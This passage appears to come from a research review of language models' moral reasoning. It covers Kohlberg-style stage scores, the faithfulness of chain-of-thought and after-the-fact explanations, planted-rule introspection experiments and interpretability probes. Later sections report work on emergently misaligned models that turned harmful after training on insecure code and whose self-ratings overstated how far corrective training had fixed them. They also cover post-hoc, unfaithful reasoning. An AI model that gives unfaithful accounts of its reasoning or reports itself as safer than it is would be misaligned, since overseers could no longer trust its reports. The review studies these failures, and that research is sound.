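| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86% of the answers were at Stages 5 and 6, compared with an estimated 20% for people. Larger models tended to score a little higher, but even the smallest, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. The average was 5.20 with the plain prompt, 5.48 with the step-by-step reasoning prompt and 5.61 with the moral philosopher prompt. These differences were not statistically significant, and Kasat and colleagues conclude that postconventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out". This conclusion goes too far, because none of their prompts asked for anything less than good moral reasoning, as some of Kim's did.

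The exact percentages are not very reliable. The judge used only Kohlberg's general framework and put 31% of the answers at Stage 6, a stage that Kohlberg's scoring manual no longer includes. The models also weren't asked follow-up questions. If a model wrote that Heinz should respect human dignity, it didn't have to explain why dignity matters or what it requires of him.

Kasat and colleagues tried three judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3, whose average ratings were very close (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35). The researchers call this high agreement, but judges with the same average can still disagree about many individual answers. All three judges had also been through alignment training, so they might have overrated the kind of language that training encourages. The researchers acknowledge this risk and recommend checking the ratings against human ones.

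The human column is also approximate. Its round numbers don't come from a single sample of people who faced these dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues attribute the baseline partly to the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded people's choices about self-driving cars but not the stage of reasoning behind them. Still, Kohlberg's longitudinal study found little Stage 5 reasoning, so a better baseline would probably leave a large gap between models and people.

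Some of the study's results also conflict with one another. The appendix shows Stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11% each, and virtually none at lower stages. This would put about 98% of all answers at Stages 5 and 6, not 86%. One caption puts the divergence between the models' stage distributions and the human one at about 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts it above 0.60 for every model. The main finding holds whether the share is 86% or 98%, since most answers are at Stages 5 and 6 in both cases.

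### Similar stages, different choices

Kasat and colleagues found that the models' average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. They call the models' responses to very different problems "logically indistinguishable" and argue that a system that responds this way isn't reasoning about the problems.

However, two answers can belong to the same stage and have little else in common. One might defend Heinz's theft by appealing to the right to life, and another might condemn a doctor's lie by appealing to the patient's right to know. The models' choices also varied with the dilemma. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed it in the doctor dilemma. Kohlberg expected people to reason at a consistent stage too, and this consistency alone doesn't show that someone isn't thinking.

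The statistic they use to support the claim measures something else. They report intraclass correlations above 0.90 for every model, but their description of the method treats the models as the subjects and the dilemmas as the raters. A correlation of this kind is high when the dilemmas rank the models in much the same order. It would remain just as high if every model scored a whole stage lower on one of the dilemmas. (One of their charts also shows a notably low value for DeepSeek V3.1, which contradicts the figure of 0.90 for all.)

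Kasat and colleagues' other main finding is a mismatch between models' reasons and choices, which they call *moral decoupling*. Overall, the stage of a model's reasoning was strongly associated with its choice (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for what the researchers considered Stage 3 or 4 actions. The mismatch was smallest in the large models with extra training in reasoning. The researchers regard it as logical incoherence and as the clearest sign that models' moral language is separate from their decisions.

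Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. In the Heinz dilemma, a respondent who decides against stealing the drug because other patients need it just as much is giving a Stage 6 reason for obeying the law. But one of Kasat and colleagues' charts labels rule-breaking as the "principled" action that postconventional reasoning should lead to, which would make this respondent incoherent even though her reason fits her choice. Their assumption has some support in the Heinz dilemma, where Kohlberg himself thought that Stage 6 reasoning nearly requires the theft, but much less in dilemmas about a promise or a doctor's honesty.

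Finding real incoherence requires checking whether each answer's argument supports its conclusion. If the argument in an answer is that life always comes before property, but the conclusion is that Heinz should let his wife die, the answer is contradictory whatever stage the argument belongs to. Even when an answer is coherent, the stated reason may not have determined the choice.

### Moral ventriloquism

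Kasat and colleagues attribute their results to what they call *moral ventriloquism*. They suggest that alignment training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it in people. When developers reward answers that appeal to rights, dignity and the prevention of harm, a model may learn to use such language in any moral dilemma, whether or not it affects the decision.

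The idea is plausible, and their evidence clearly shows that models write this way. The evidence that alignment training is responsible is weaker. Models with general alignment training used a richer moral vocabulary than those tuned for writing computer code. Kasat and colleagues also say that one of the coding models, Qwen3-30B Coder, had lower stage scores than its general-purpose counterparts, but in their own figures it averaged 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size from the same developer, averaged 5.00, the lowest of all 13 models. A better test would compare the same model before and after alignment training.

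The evidence that no real reasoning lies behind the language is weaker still. Kasat and colleagues expected that if models truly developed moral reasoning, their scores would resemble those of ordinary adults, with Stage 4 the most common. A group of moral philosophers would also fail by that standard. Nor is there an obvious reason why a model should acquire moral reasoning in the order that children do. Children learn to count long before they learn algebra, but a program can really solve equations without having learned to count first.

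The researchers present ventriloquism as a hypothesis that would need evidence from inside the models, and they admit a possible circularity, since Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to produce. This circularity is a good reason to accept their more modest conclusion that a high stage doesn't reliably show that a model can reason morally or is ready for use. A model would get high scores whether it had learned to reason well or only to sound as its developers wanted.

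### The same score from a person and a model

Psychologists can infer more from a person's score of 60 on the DIT than how she ranked some considerations. High scorers tend to be better educated, as *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* notes, and to understand moral arguments better and behave slightly better. These traits go together in people, probably because most of us learn to talk about rights and social cooperation gradually, while we study, argue and live with others.

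The DIT works in a similar way to a vocabulary test. If someone can define 45 of 50 unusual words, she probably knows thousands of others, because people who know such words have usually read a lot. The inference fails if she has memorised the list, even though all her definitions are correct. Language models may not have memorised the DIT, but they have learned from far more moral writing than any person could read, and without the experiences that usually accompany it. We therefore can't use the correlations found in people to infer what else a high-scoring model can do.

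*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) illustrates the problem using a different scale of development. It places GPT-5.4 at Stage 4, partly because the model's answers show that it can recognise when it has "outgrown an old pattern". A person who wrote that would normally be reporting a change over months or years, but a model can write it because many people have written similar sentences.

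Recognition tests are especially prone to this problem. The DIT's cryptic questions are meant to appeal only to respondents who already have the relevant ideas. But a model could give the same high ranking to a phrase such as "the basis for social cooperation" either because it has learned that such phrases often appear in respected moral writing or because it has worked out how social cooperation bears on Mustaq's decision to take the food.

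A high score still shows that a model can distinguish these considerations from others and rank them as educated people often would, which GPT-3 could not do. That could make a model useful for finding arguments that a student or an ethics committee has overlooked. But a high score doesn't show how the model would judge an unfamiliar case or how it would act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends studying what models write about moral situations separately from whether they have moral competence.

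Tanmay and colleagues end by asking whether language models should replace judges and jurors if they one day outscore human experts. We would not choose human jurors by their P scores, which are only weakly related to how people behave. None of these studies measured that relationship in models.

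## Do a language model's stated reasons account for its moral judgements?

Tests in Kohlberg's tradition score the reasons a model gives for its moral choices. Kasat and colleagues also compared those reasons with the choices, but neither procedure can show whether the reasons produced the choices. Researchers can investigate this more directly in a language model than in a person, because they can run the model again with its reasoning altered, or train it to decide by a rule they have chosen and then ask it to state the rule. Such experiments suggest that some models can report simple decision rules fairly accurately, but it is much less clear whether they can report the moral principles they learned in ordinary training.

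### What would make each kind of account faithful

A model can account for a moral judgement by writing a chain of thought before its answer, by explaining the answer afterwards, or by stating its general principles. An account is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer, but how to test this depends on the kind of account.

A chain of thought can help cause the answer, because a model takes everything it has written so far as input when it chooses the next word. The chain is faithful if the answer depends on the reasoning in the way the text suggests. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that tested this in Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning probably didn't determine it. Faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the structure of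 the reasoning, so a result for arithmetic may not hold for moral dilemmas.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model writes steps that lead to an answer it has already settled on. In a *spurious reasoning chain*, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. A chain can also give only true causes of the answer but leave out the most important one.

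*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that on some tasks models give the correct answer even without a chain of thought, which suggests that they may "know" it before they start to reason. This isn't conclusive, since a model could reach the same answer in different ways with and without reasoning. Altering the reasoning while the model is using it is a better test.

An explanation written after a verdict can't have caused it, so it can be faithful only as a report, and the factors it names must be ones that changed the verdict. Researchers can check this with pairs of cases that differ in one factor. The verdict is also already in the model's context when it writes the explanation, so it can produce a plausible reason much as someone else reading the verdict could. A general statement of principles has to fit many verdicts at once. It is faithful if the principles shaped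 those verdicts, in which case it should also predict new ones, including verdicts on cases where a rival principle would give a different answer.

*MoReBench* (2025) argues that reasoning traces are informative about moral tasks in particular. To judge a complicated case, a model has to identify the relevant considerations, weigh them and reach a coherent conclusion, and it may need the written text as working memory. This argument is good for long, messy cases but weaker for a forced choice between saving one pedestrian and saving five, which a model can easily make in one word.

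### Reasons before and after a decision

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 forced choices similar to those in Oh and Demberg's study. In each, the model had to decide which of two groups a self-driving car should save. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, social status or fitness. The researchers told models either to reason step by step before deciding or to decide first and then give their reasoning.

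Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight are consequentialist, meaning they appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or someone's future contributions. The other eight are deontological, meaning they appeal to duties, rights or fairness, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Its classifications agreed well with human annotations of a sample.

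The table gives averages across all the models. In the first five rows, +1 means every reason was consequentialist and −1 means every reason was deontological. In the last row, 1 means the models always saved the larger group when the groups differed in size.

| Averages in Samway and colleagues | Reasoning before the decision | Reasoning after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons, all dilemmas | +0.05 | +0.23 |
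| Dilemmas about age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Dilemmas about gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Dilemmas about social status | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Dilemmas about fitness | +0.03 | +0.24 |
| Tendency to save the larger group | 0.79 | 0.64 |

In Samway and colleagues' study, the reasons given before a decision were almost evenly split on average, with about 53% consequentialist and 47% deontological (a balance of +0.05), although the abstract describes this reasoning as favouring duties. Deontological reasons outnumbered consequentialist ones only in dilemmas about gender and social status. The shift between the two conditions is much clearer, since about 62% of the reasons given after a decision were consequentialist.

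The last row shows that the order also changed what the models chose. When they reasoned first, they saved the larger group more often, although they appealed to outcomes less. The two sets of reasons therefore partly explain different decisions, and both could be accurate, so the difference between them does not show that models judge by one set of reasons and justify themselves with another.

Suppose a model saves five criminals over one doctor when it reasons first, but saves the doctor when it decides first. It might explain the first choice by the equal worth of every life, which Samway and colleagues class as deontological, and the second by what the doctor will contribute, which they class as consequentialist. They suggest that a model that has to decide immediately may rely on associations between kinds of people and their value, then construct an argument about outcomes to fit its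 choice.

Researchers could separate the effect on reasons from the effect on decisions by comparing only runs that reached the same decision. They could also let a model reason and decide, delete the reasoning, and ask it to explain the decision. If the grounds in the explanation regularly differed from those in the deleted reasoning, at least one of the two accounts would be incomplete or wrong.

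Samway and colleagues have some evidence that reasoning before the decision is more faithful. Models that cited certain reasons more often, such as the number of lives, also tended to save the larger group more often, and these correlations were generally much stronger for reasons given before the decision. However, the correlations compare whole models, so they don't show that a particular chain of thought produced a particular choice, and the researchers say they can't establish causality. A chain of thought written to fit an already settled answer would also match that answer.

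The study also has some bearing on the hypothesis that alignment training causes moral ventriloquism. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after training on people's preferences between answers. The three larger models' reasons shifted slightly towards duties and the smallest model's towards outcomes, while all four saved the larger group more often. Four models is a small sample, but the training changed these models' choices as well as their language.

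### The same verdict on different grounds

Even if a model's stated reasons are hard to check against its own decisions, researchers can compare them with the reasons people give for the same verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 500 short cases from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios often used to test models. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, as did seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of the cases.

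For three of the five kinds of case, the people and the models also chose reasons from a fixed list. Some questions let respondents choose several principles, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. For these, the researchers measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number that at least one chose. If one respondent chose harm and another chose harm and honesty, the overlap was 1/2. On the other questions, each respondent chose a single reason, and the researchers counted how often two respondents chose the same one.

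| Agreement about reasons in Machidon and colleagues | Between people | Between a person and a model | Between the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles behind judgements about duties | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main reason for accepting or rejecting an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

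Machidon and colleagues emphasise the low agreement between people and models, but people didn't agree much with each other either. For everyday wrongs, a person's principles overlapped with a model's about five-sixths as much as with another person's. The figures for agreement between people and models include four smaller models as well as the three that did best on verdicts. The leading models agreed with each other much more than people did, which may partly reflect similar training.

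The models' reasons differed from people's in a consistent direction. In one case, a driver says he doesn't have to pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models said it was morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). In judgements about duties, people cited keeping promises more than any other principle, and the models cited it much less often than people did.

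This could matter in new cases. If someone rejects the driver's excuse because stealing is wrong, she may accept an equally irrelevant excuse that involves no wrongdoing. Whether a model would do this depends on its operative principle, but Machidon and colleagues state that they measured only the grounds that models express. The human reasons have the same limitation. Whether a person and a model cite the same principle therefore does not establish whether they respond to the same features of a case. Choosing a reason from a list is also closer to the Defining Issues Test than to explaining oneself unprompted.

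### General principles and particular verdicts

A model's stated principles can fail to match its judgements even if each separate explanation sounds reasonable. Nunes and colleagues tested this in 2024 using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), they found a systematic gap between the principles that models stated and the judgements they made. Researchers have since called such gaps "moral hypocrisy".

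"Hypocrisy" is too strong a word for the evidence. A hypocrite knows what her principles require and exempts herself from them, but a model may have no stable principles, or may respond differently to abstract questions than to stories. Some gaps between a model's stated values and its verdicts may not even be inconsistencies, since someone can care a great deal about loyalty in general and still think a particular disloyal act was justified. The finding is more useful as a warning that a model's answers to a questionnaire about values may not predict its verdicts.

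The review also describes earlier work by Simmons, who found that models tailor their moral rationalisations to the political identity mentioned in a prompt. If a model offers one set of principles to a conservative and another to a liberal but judges cases the same way for both, at least one of those sets doesn't describe what produced its verdicts.

*OMIT the Action* (2026) includes a procedure in which the model first states its position on a dilemma as a one-sentence principle, without saying yes or no or using the question's action verb. It then applies that principle to the question. This makes it easy to see whether the verdict follows from the principle. But a match wouldn't show that the model judges by the same principle when it isn't asked to state one, because stating it first may change the verdict.

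Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' general descriptions of themselves change when their behaviour does. They further trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. Such training can make a model broadly harmful, so that it insults people or gives dangerous advice on unrelated topics. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each point, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful.

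Across all 15 versions, self-ratings correlated .79 with measured harmfulness, even though the models had seen no descriptions of their own behaviour. But the corrective training lowered the self-ratings more than the harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on wrong trivia answers had an average harmfulness of 0.71 and rated themselves at 0.62. After the corrective training, their harmfulness was still 0.43, but they rated themselves at only 0.14. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts the worst of ten responses. Even so, anyone relying on the self-ratings would have overestimated how much of the problem had been fixed.

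The correlation could also arise without the model examining itself, because training that makes a model answer like a malicious character could also make it describe itself like one. Even an accurate description such as "I am harmful" does little to explain why the model gave a particular verdict.

### Asking for a rule that the experimenters planted

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific kind of self-knowledge in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models decision rules whose exact content the researchers knew. They invented rules for 100 characters, each of whom always chose between two items of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. Each kind of item had five attributes, such as a condo's floor area or ceiling height, and each character's rule gave every attribute a random weight from −100 to +100.

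Suppose, using only two attributes, that Macbeth gives quiet a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, so he prefers small condos. With each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, he would score a quiet, large condo and a noisier, small one as follows:

80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.8 = 40

80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.1 = 36

He would choose the quiet one. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 such choices for each character. The training data showed which option the character preferred but not the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers statistically estimated the weights that best fitted those choices. These estimates correlated .84 and .87 with the original weights, so the models had largely learned the rules.

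The researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They asked in separate sessions, so the models couldn't see their earlier choices and infer the weights from them. The models' reports correlated .54 (GPT-4o) and .50 (GPT-4o mini) with the weights that fitted their choices. When the original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, answered the same questions, the correlations were .10 and −.01.

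The original models serve as the equivalent of the outside observers in Nisbett and Wilson's applicant study, whose guesses were as accurate as the participants' own reports. Here, the weights were random, so general knowledge was almost useless, and the trained models did much better than such knowledge would allow. However, a correlation of about .5 still leaves roughly three-quarters of the variation in the weights unexplained.

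Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to .74 and .75. They also report that this training made the models better at describing preferences that had not come from the experiment, which is the result most relevant to moral judgement. They leave open whether the models are introspecting.

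Another possible explanation is that, in learning how Macbeth chooses, a model comes to represent facts about him, such as that he likes small condos, and uses them both to choose for him and to describe him. Its reports would then be accurate and would draw on the same facts as its choices, but giving them would be more like describing a character it knows than observing its own decisions.

### When a model can decide but can't say why

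Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. They tested copies of a 32-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training. They scored each copy's choices by how closely they followed the planted weights, and its self-reports by how closely they matched the weights behind its choices.

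| Correlations for the 32-billion-parameter model in Atkinson and colleagues | Decisions | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps of training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 steps of training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 training steps, the model consistently decided by rules that it could hardly describe. By 3,000 steps, it could describe them well, though nobody had trained it to do so. Smaller Qwen3 models trained in the usual way also learned to decide well, but they never learned to describe the planted rules accurately. Good performance on a task is therefore poor evidence that a model can report how it does the task.

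Atkinson and colleagues call a self-report *faithful* if it is accurate, and *grounded* if it also arises from the process it describes. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both, and call a model whose reports are accurate but not grounded a "correct confabulator". This distinction is close to the one between having access to one's principle and guessing it correctly.

To look for grounding, the researchers examined which parts of the network affected decisions and which affected self-reports. They prepared 32 pairs of models that decided about equally well, but in each pair only one reported on itself accurately. The accurate models used more similar parts of the newly trained weights for the two tasks, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the inaccurate models. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions. The researchers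 also kept only the parts most important for one task and switched off the rest. Those parts accounted for much more of the performance on the other task in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones.

This is better evidence of grounding than a correlation between reports and choices. But similarity varied so much within each group that it can't show whether any one model's reports are grounded. The rules were also very simple, and the researchers don't know whether the method would work for more complex decisions.

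### What planted weights can and can't settle

In studies of people, researchers have to infer a person's operative principle, usually from only a few of her verdicts and the average pattern in a group. If her explanation doesn't match the principle they expected, she may have misreported her principle or they may have inferred the wrong one. When researchers plant a rule in a language model, they know the correct report and can check each model's choices to confirm that it learned the rule. They can also ask about the rule in a new session, so the model can't infer it from its own recent behaviour.

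The closest human study is probably the one that used hypnosis to make participants feel disgust at a particular word. But its experimenters couldn't give each participant five random preferences, observe thousands of choices and then erase any memory of making them.

These experiments are convincing because the weights were random, so a model could not guess from general knowledge that, for example, Macbeth dislikes floor space. Moral principles are much easier to guess, because models have read countless passages in which respectable moral judges mention harm, fairness and honesty. A model could thus state its moral principles fairly accurately without any access to what produced its verdicts. Atkinson and colleagues saw a version of this before they had trained their models on any character's preferences. All but the smallest could already describe their choices better than chance, probably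 because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions.

Moral ventriloquism is a further complication, because alignment training could teach a model to state a moral principle before the model learns to follow it, if it ever does. Plunkett's models, by contrast, learned to choose for Macbeth before they were trained to describe his preferences.

Moral principles may also be much harder to put into words than five numbers. A model may respond to a combination of intention, physical contact and the size of the groups, and weigh them differently from one story to another. If it has no stable principle, it would have to say so for its report to be accurate. Experiments with planted weights show that some models can describe their own decision-making accurately, but not how often models do so when explaining their judgement of Heinz.

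### Models and harmless taboos

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on the kind of stories about harmless taboo acts used to study moral dumbfounding in people. The models' verdicts were similar to people's, though slightly more lenient. The models' ratings of how much an act bothered them predicted how wrong they judged it, but their ratings of its harmfulness did not.

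This resembles the finding by Stanley and colleagues that disgust usually predicted people's verdicts better than harm did. In a language model, though, the correlation might only reflect how people write, since those who call an act disturbing often also call it wrong. The correlation also doesn't show that the models were dumbfounded. Because models can produce a relevant-sounding reason for almost anything, they may be more likely to confabulate a reason than to report having none.

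In a second study, GPT-5 could take actions as well as answer questions. It consistently condemned the taboo acts, yet often complied when someone asked it to help with them. It always refused in a comparison case where the person was openly malicious. The researchers see this as a failure to turn moral judgement into action. They may be right, but someone can think an act is wrong and still think adults should be free to do it. Finding out whether GPT-5 was inconsistent would require asking it why it helped, then checking whether the reason it gave predicted when it helped in other cases.

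### Controlled pairs, and a test that would add explanations

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran the part of such an experiment that concerns verdicts. They started with 302 dilemmas in which a model could follow a moral rule or break it, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They wrote versions that emphasised the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people such as the decision-maker's family.

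Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Emphasising the benefits had the largest average effect on the models. Among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas, a personal relationship had the largest effect (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (11) and emphasised benefits (8). The researchers averaged over different question wordings and option orders, so a preference for option "A" can't explain the models' shifts. However, the added passages sometimes changed more than one thing. For example, replacing strangers with family changes both whom the decision-maker loves and what duties he has.

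These results show what influences models' choices, but Sauter and Schirmer's main experiments didn't ask models to explain the differences. Cushman and colleagues gave people controlled pairs and asked them to justify the contrast, but none of the model studies described here combines the two. Researchers could do so with a design like the following.

Suppose gas is leaking towards five workers. An operator can save them by locking a corridor door, which traps a visitor inside with the gas and kills him. In one version, the lock also closes the gas valve, so the visitor's death is a side effect. In the other, the valve closes only while a sensor detects someone in the corridor, so the operator needs the visitor to be there. The researchers would write perhaps 30 such pairs, plus pairs that varied physical contact or other factors. They would give the model each scenario many times in separate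 sessions.

Suppose the model permits the operator to lock the door in 80 of 100 sessions when the death is a side effect, and in 50 of 100 when it is a means. If the difference recurs across most of the pairs, the intention principle is operative for this model. In a new session, the researchers would show the model both scenarios with its usual verdicts and ask why the verdicts differ.

They would also give the same texts and verdicts to another model and tell it that someone else had made the judgements. If the first model names the right difference in 70% of the pairs and the other in 68%, the explanations are accurate but add almost nothing to what an outsider could infer. A much larger gap would suggest that the first model had access to information about itself, but only if the second were equally good at comparing texts.

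In some sessions, the researchers could reverse the verdicts, as in the choice blindness experiment. If the model defended the reversed verdicts just as fluently, that would show it can construct a justification for either pattern. The researchers could also train copies of the model to follow a known principle, using examples that never state the rule. Some copies would learn to judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, and others would learn the reverse. Because the second rule is unusual, a copy that followed it would probably misstate its rule if it only guessed what a sensible moral judge would say.

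### Looking inside the model

Some researchers study a model's internal activity as it makes a moral judgement, which could provide a way to check its stated reasons without relying on its words. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activity that correspond to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models. They found distinguishable patterns, and strengthening or weakening one shifted the model's moral answers in the expected direction. This is evidence that such patterns can influence verdicts and don't just accompany moral language.

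But a pattern that changes moral answers may not be specifically moral. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 models with pairs of short phrases. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, while others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The components that changed moral verdicts were just as important for the other judgements of conduct. On scenarios from ETHICS, removing ten of these components reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random components reduced it by 1% to 3%.

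Liga and colleagues also examined internal features that had seemed to detect moral content, and found that most responded mainly to the word "morally" in the prompt. A researcher who had labelled such a feature "moral concern" might have mistaken its activity for confirmation of a model's stated reason, when it showed only that the prompt contained that word.

With suitable controls, these methods could test particular explanations. If a model's stated reason for condemning an act is that the act was unfair, researchers could weaken the pattern for fairness and see whether the verdict softens more than when they weaken the pattern for loyalty. They would need to use stories that describe unfair treatment without calling it unfair, to rule out a pattern that responds only to the word.

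## What would show moral competence in an artificial agent?

A model's stated reasons could describe exactly what produced its verdicts and still be bad reasons. They could also be good reasons that the model fails to apply to the next case. Anyone who wants a model's help with a decision such as who should receive a donated kidney needs evidence of how well it judges, including in cases nobody has tested. The oldest proposal is to compare the machine with a person.

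### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if she can't tell them apart. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a *moral Turing test*, in which the conversation is only about morality. One attraction is that nobody has to agree on a theory of ethics first. But Allen and his colleagues noticed that the interrogator might recognise the machine because it answers better than the person. They therefore also considered a comparative version, in which she judges which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if she doesn't pick it more often than the person.

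Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in 2016 that such tests reward persuasive talk. A machine could speak movingly about promises and then break one, but the interrogator would hear only what it said. They wanted people to be able to verify how a system reaches its decisions rather than rely on the impression it makes.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the test with GPT-4, which is now long out of date. People rated the model's moral explanations as better than those written by other people, but they could tell better than chance which ones came from the model. GPT-4 did well on the comparative kind of test but failed the original kind, and the quality of its answers may have helped people identify it. Its advantage was larger for acts that directly harmed someone than for breaches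 of convention.

These ratings show which explanations readers preferred. They don't answer Arnold and Scheutz, because readers would rate a fluent explanation highly whether or not the model would use it to judge the next case. The human explanations used for comparison were also fairly weak, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest that future studies use explanations by people trained in ethics.

### Right answers for the right reasons

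*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), a paper in *Nature* by Julia Haas and colleagues, distinguishes *moral performance* from *moral competence*. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate. It is competent only if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the philosopher and co-author Joshua May teaches, describes the main obstacles to testing for competence.

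A model may only be imitating moral reasoning it has read. Haas and her colleagues call this the "facsimile problem", according to *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*. Models have read experts' published tests and commentary on the answers, so the researchers want adversarial questions, which are new to the model and designed to catch imitation. In their example, a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child, who will also be the son's half-brother. The story sounds like incest, although no relatives have sex. A model that relied on the resemblance might mistake the donation for incest and condemn it.

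Another obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and their importance depends on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and her colleagues propose swapping both kinds of detail into the same question to see whether the verdict changes only when a morally relevant detail does. They also want researchers to vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or called for a brief open reply.

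This method resembles a controlled pair, but to test for competence, the experimenter must also decide whether the difference between the two cases *ought* to change the verdict. Cushman and his colleagues only had to find out whether physical contact did change people's verdicts. The decision is easy when the cases differ only in the day of the week. It is hard when they differ in whether a harm is a means or a side effect, because philosophers disagree about whether that matters morally.

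Moral pluralism makes the problem worse because customs and values vary between cultures. Haas and her colleagues think the answer may be a global effort to write tests for particular cultures. They also argue that a model with many kinds of users should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments. May doubts that current systems are morally competent, but he says nobody yet has the tests to establish it.

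### Finding what matters in a story

Nearly every detail in the Heinz dilemma bears on whether Heinz should steal the drug, and the dilemma ends with that question. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models and found only one that required models to pick out the morally relevant details from raw information. They compare the usual practice of giving models preselected details to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest.

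Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested this missing step. They gave people and models short stories and asked them to name up to five morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each matters, recommend an action and say what else they would want to know. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, all now out of date. Members of the public then compared the answers in pairs.

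The first experiment used 12 dilemmas from earlier research, including the Heinz dilemma. No model did significantly worse than the non-expert humans on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. GPT-4o's estimated advantage at identifying relevant features implies that assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers used new stories with neutral wording and plenty of irrelevant detail. In one, which never mentions neglect, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. It has been raining, and a train passes. Boxes and bags cover the floors. The three children are thin, have holes in their clothes, and try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The question is what else,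 if anything, he should do.

On these stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than the non-experts at identifying which features mattered. Assessors would prefer Claude's answer to the human one only about 41% of the time. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons for the features they named and at reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than people at saying what further information would help.

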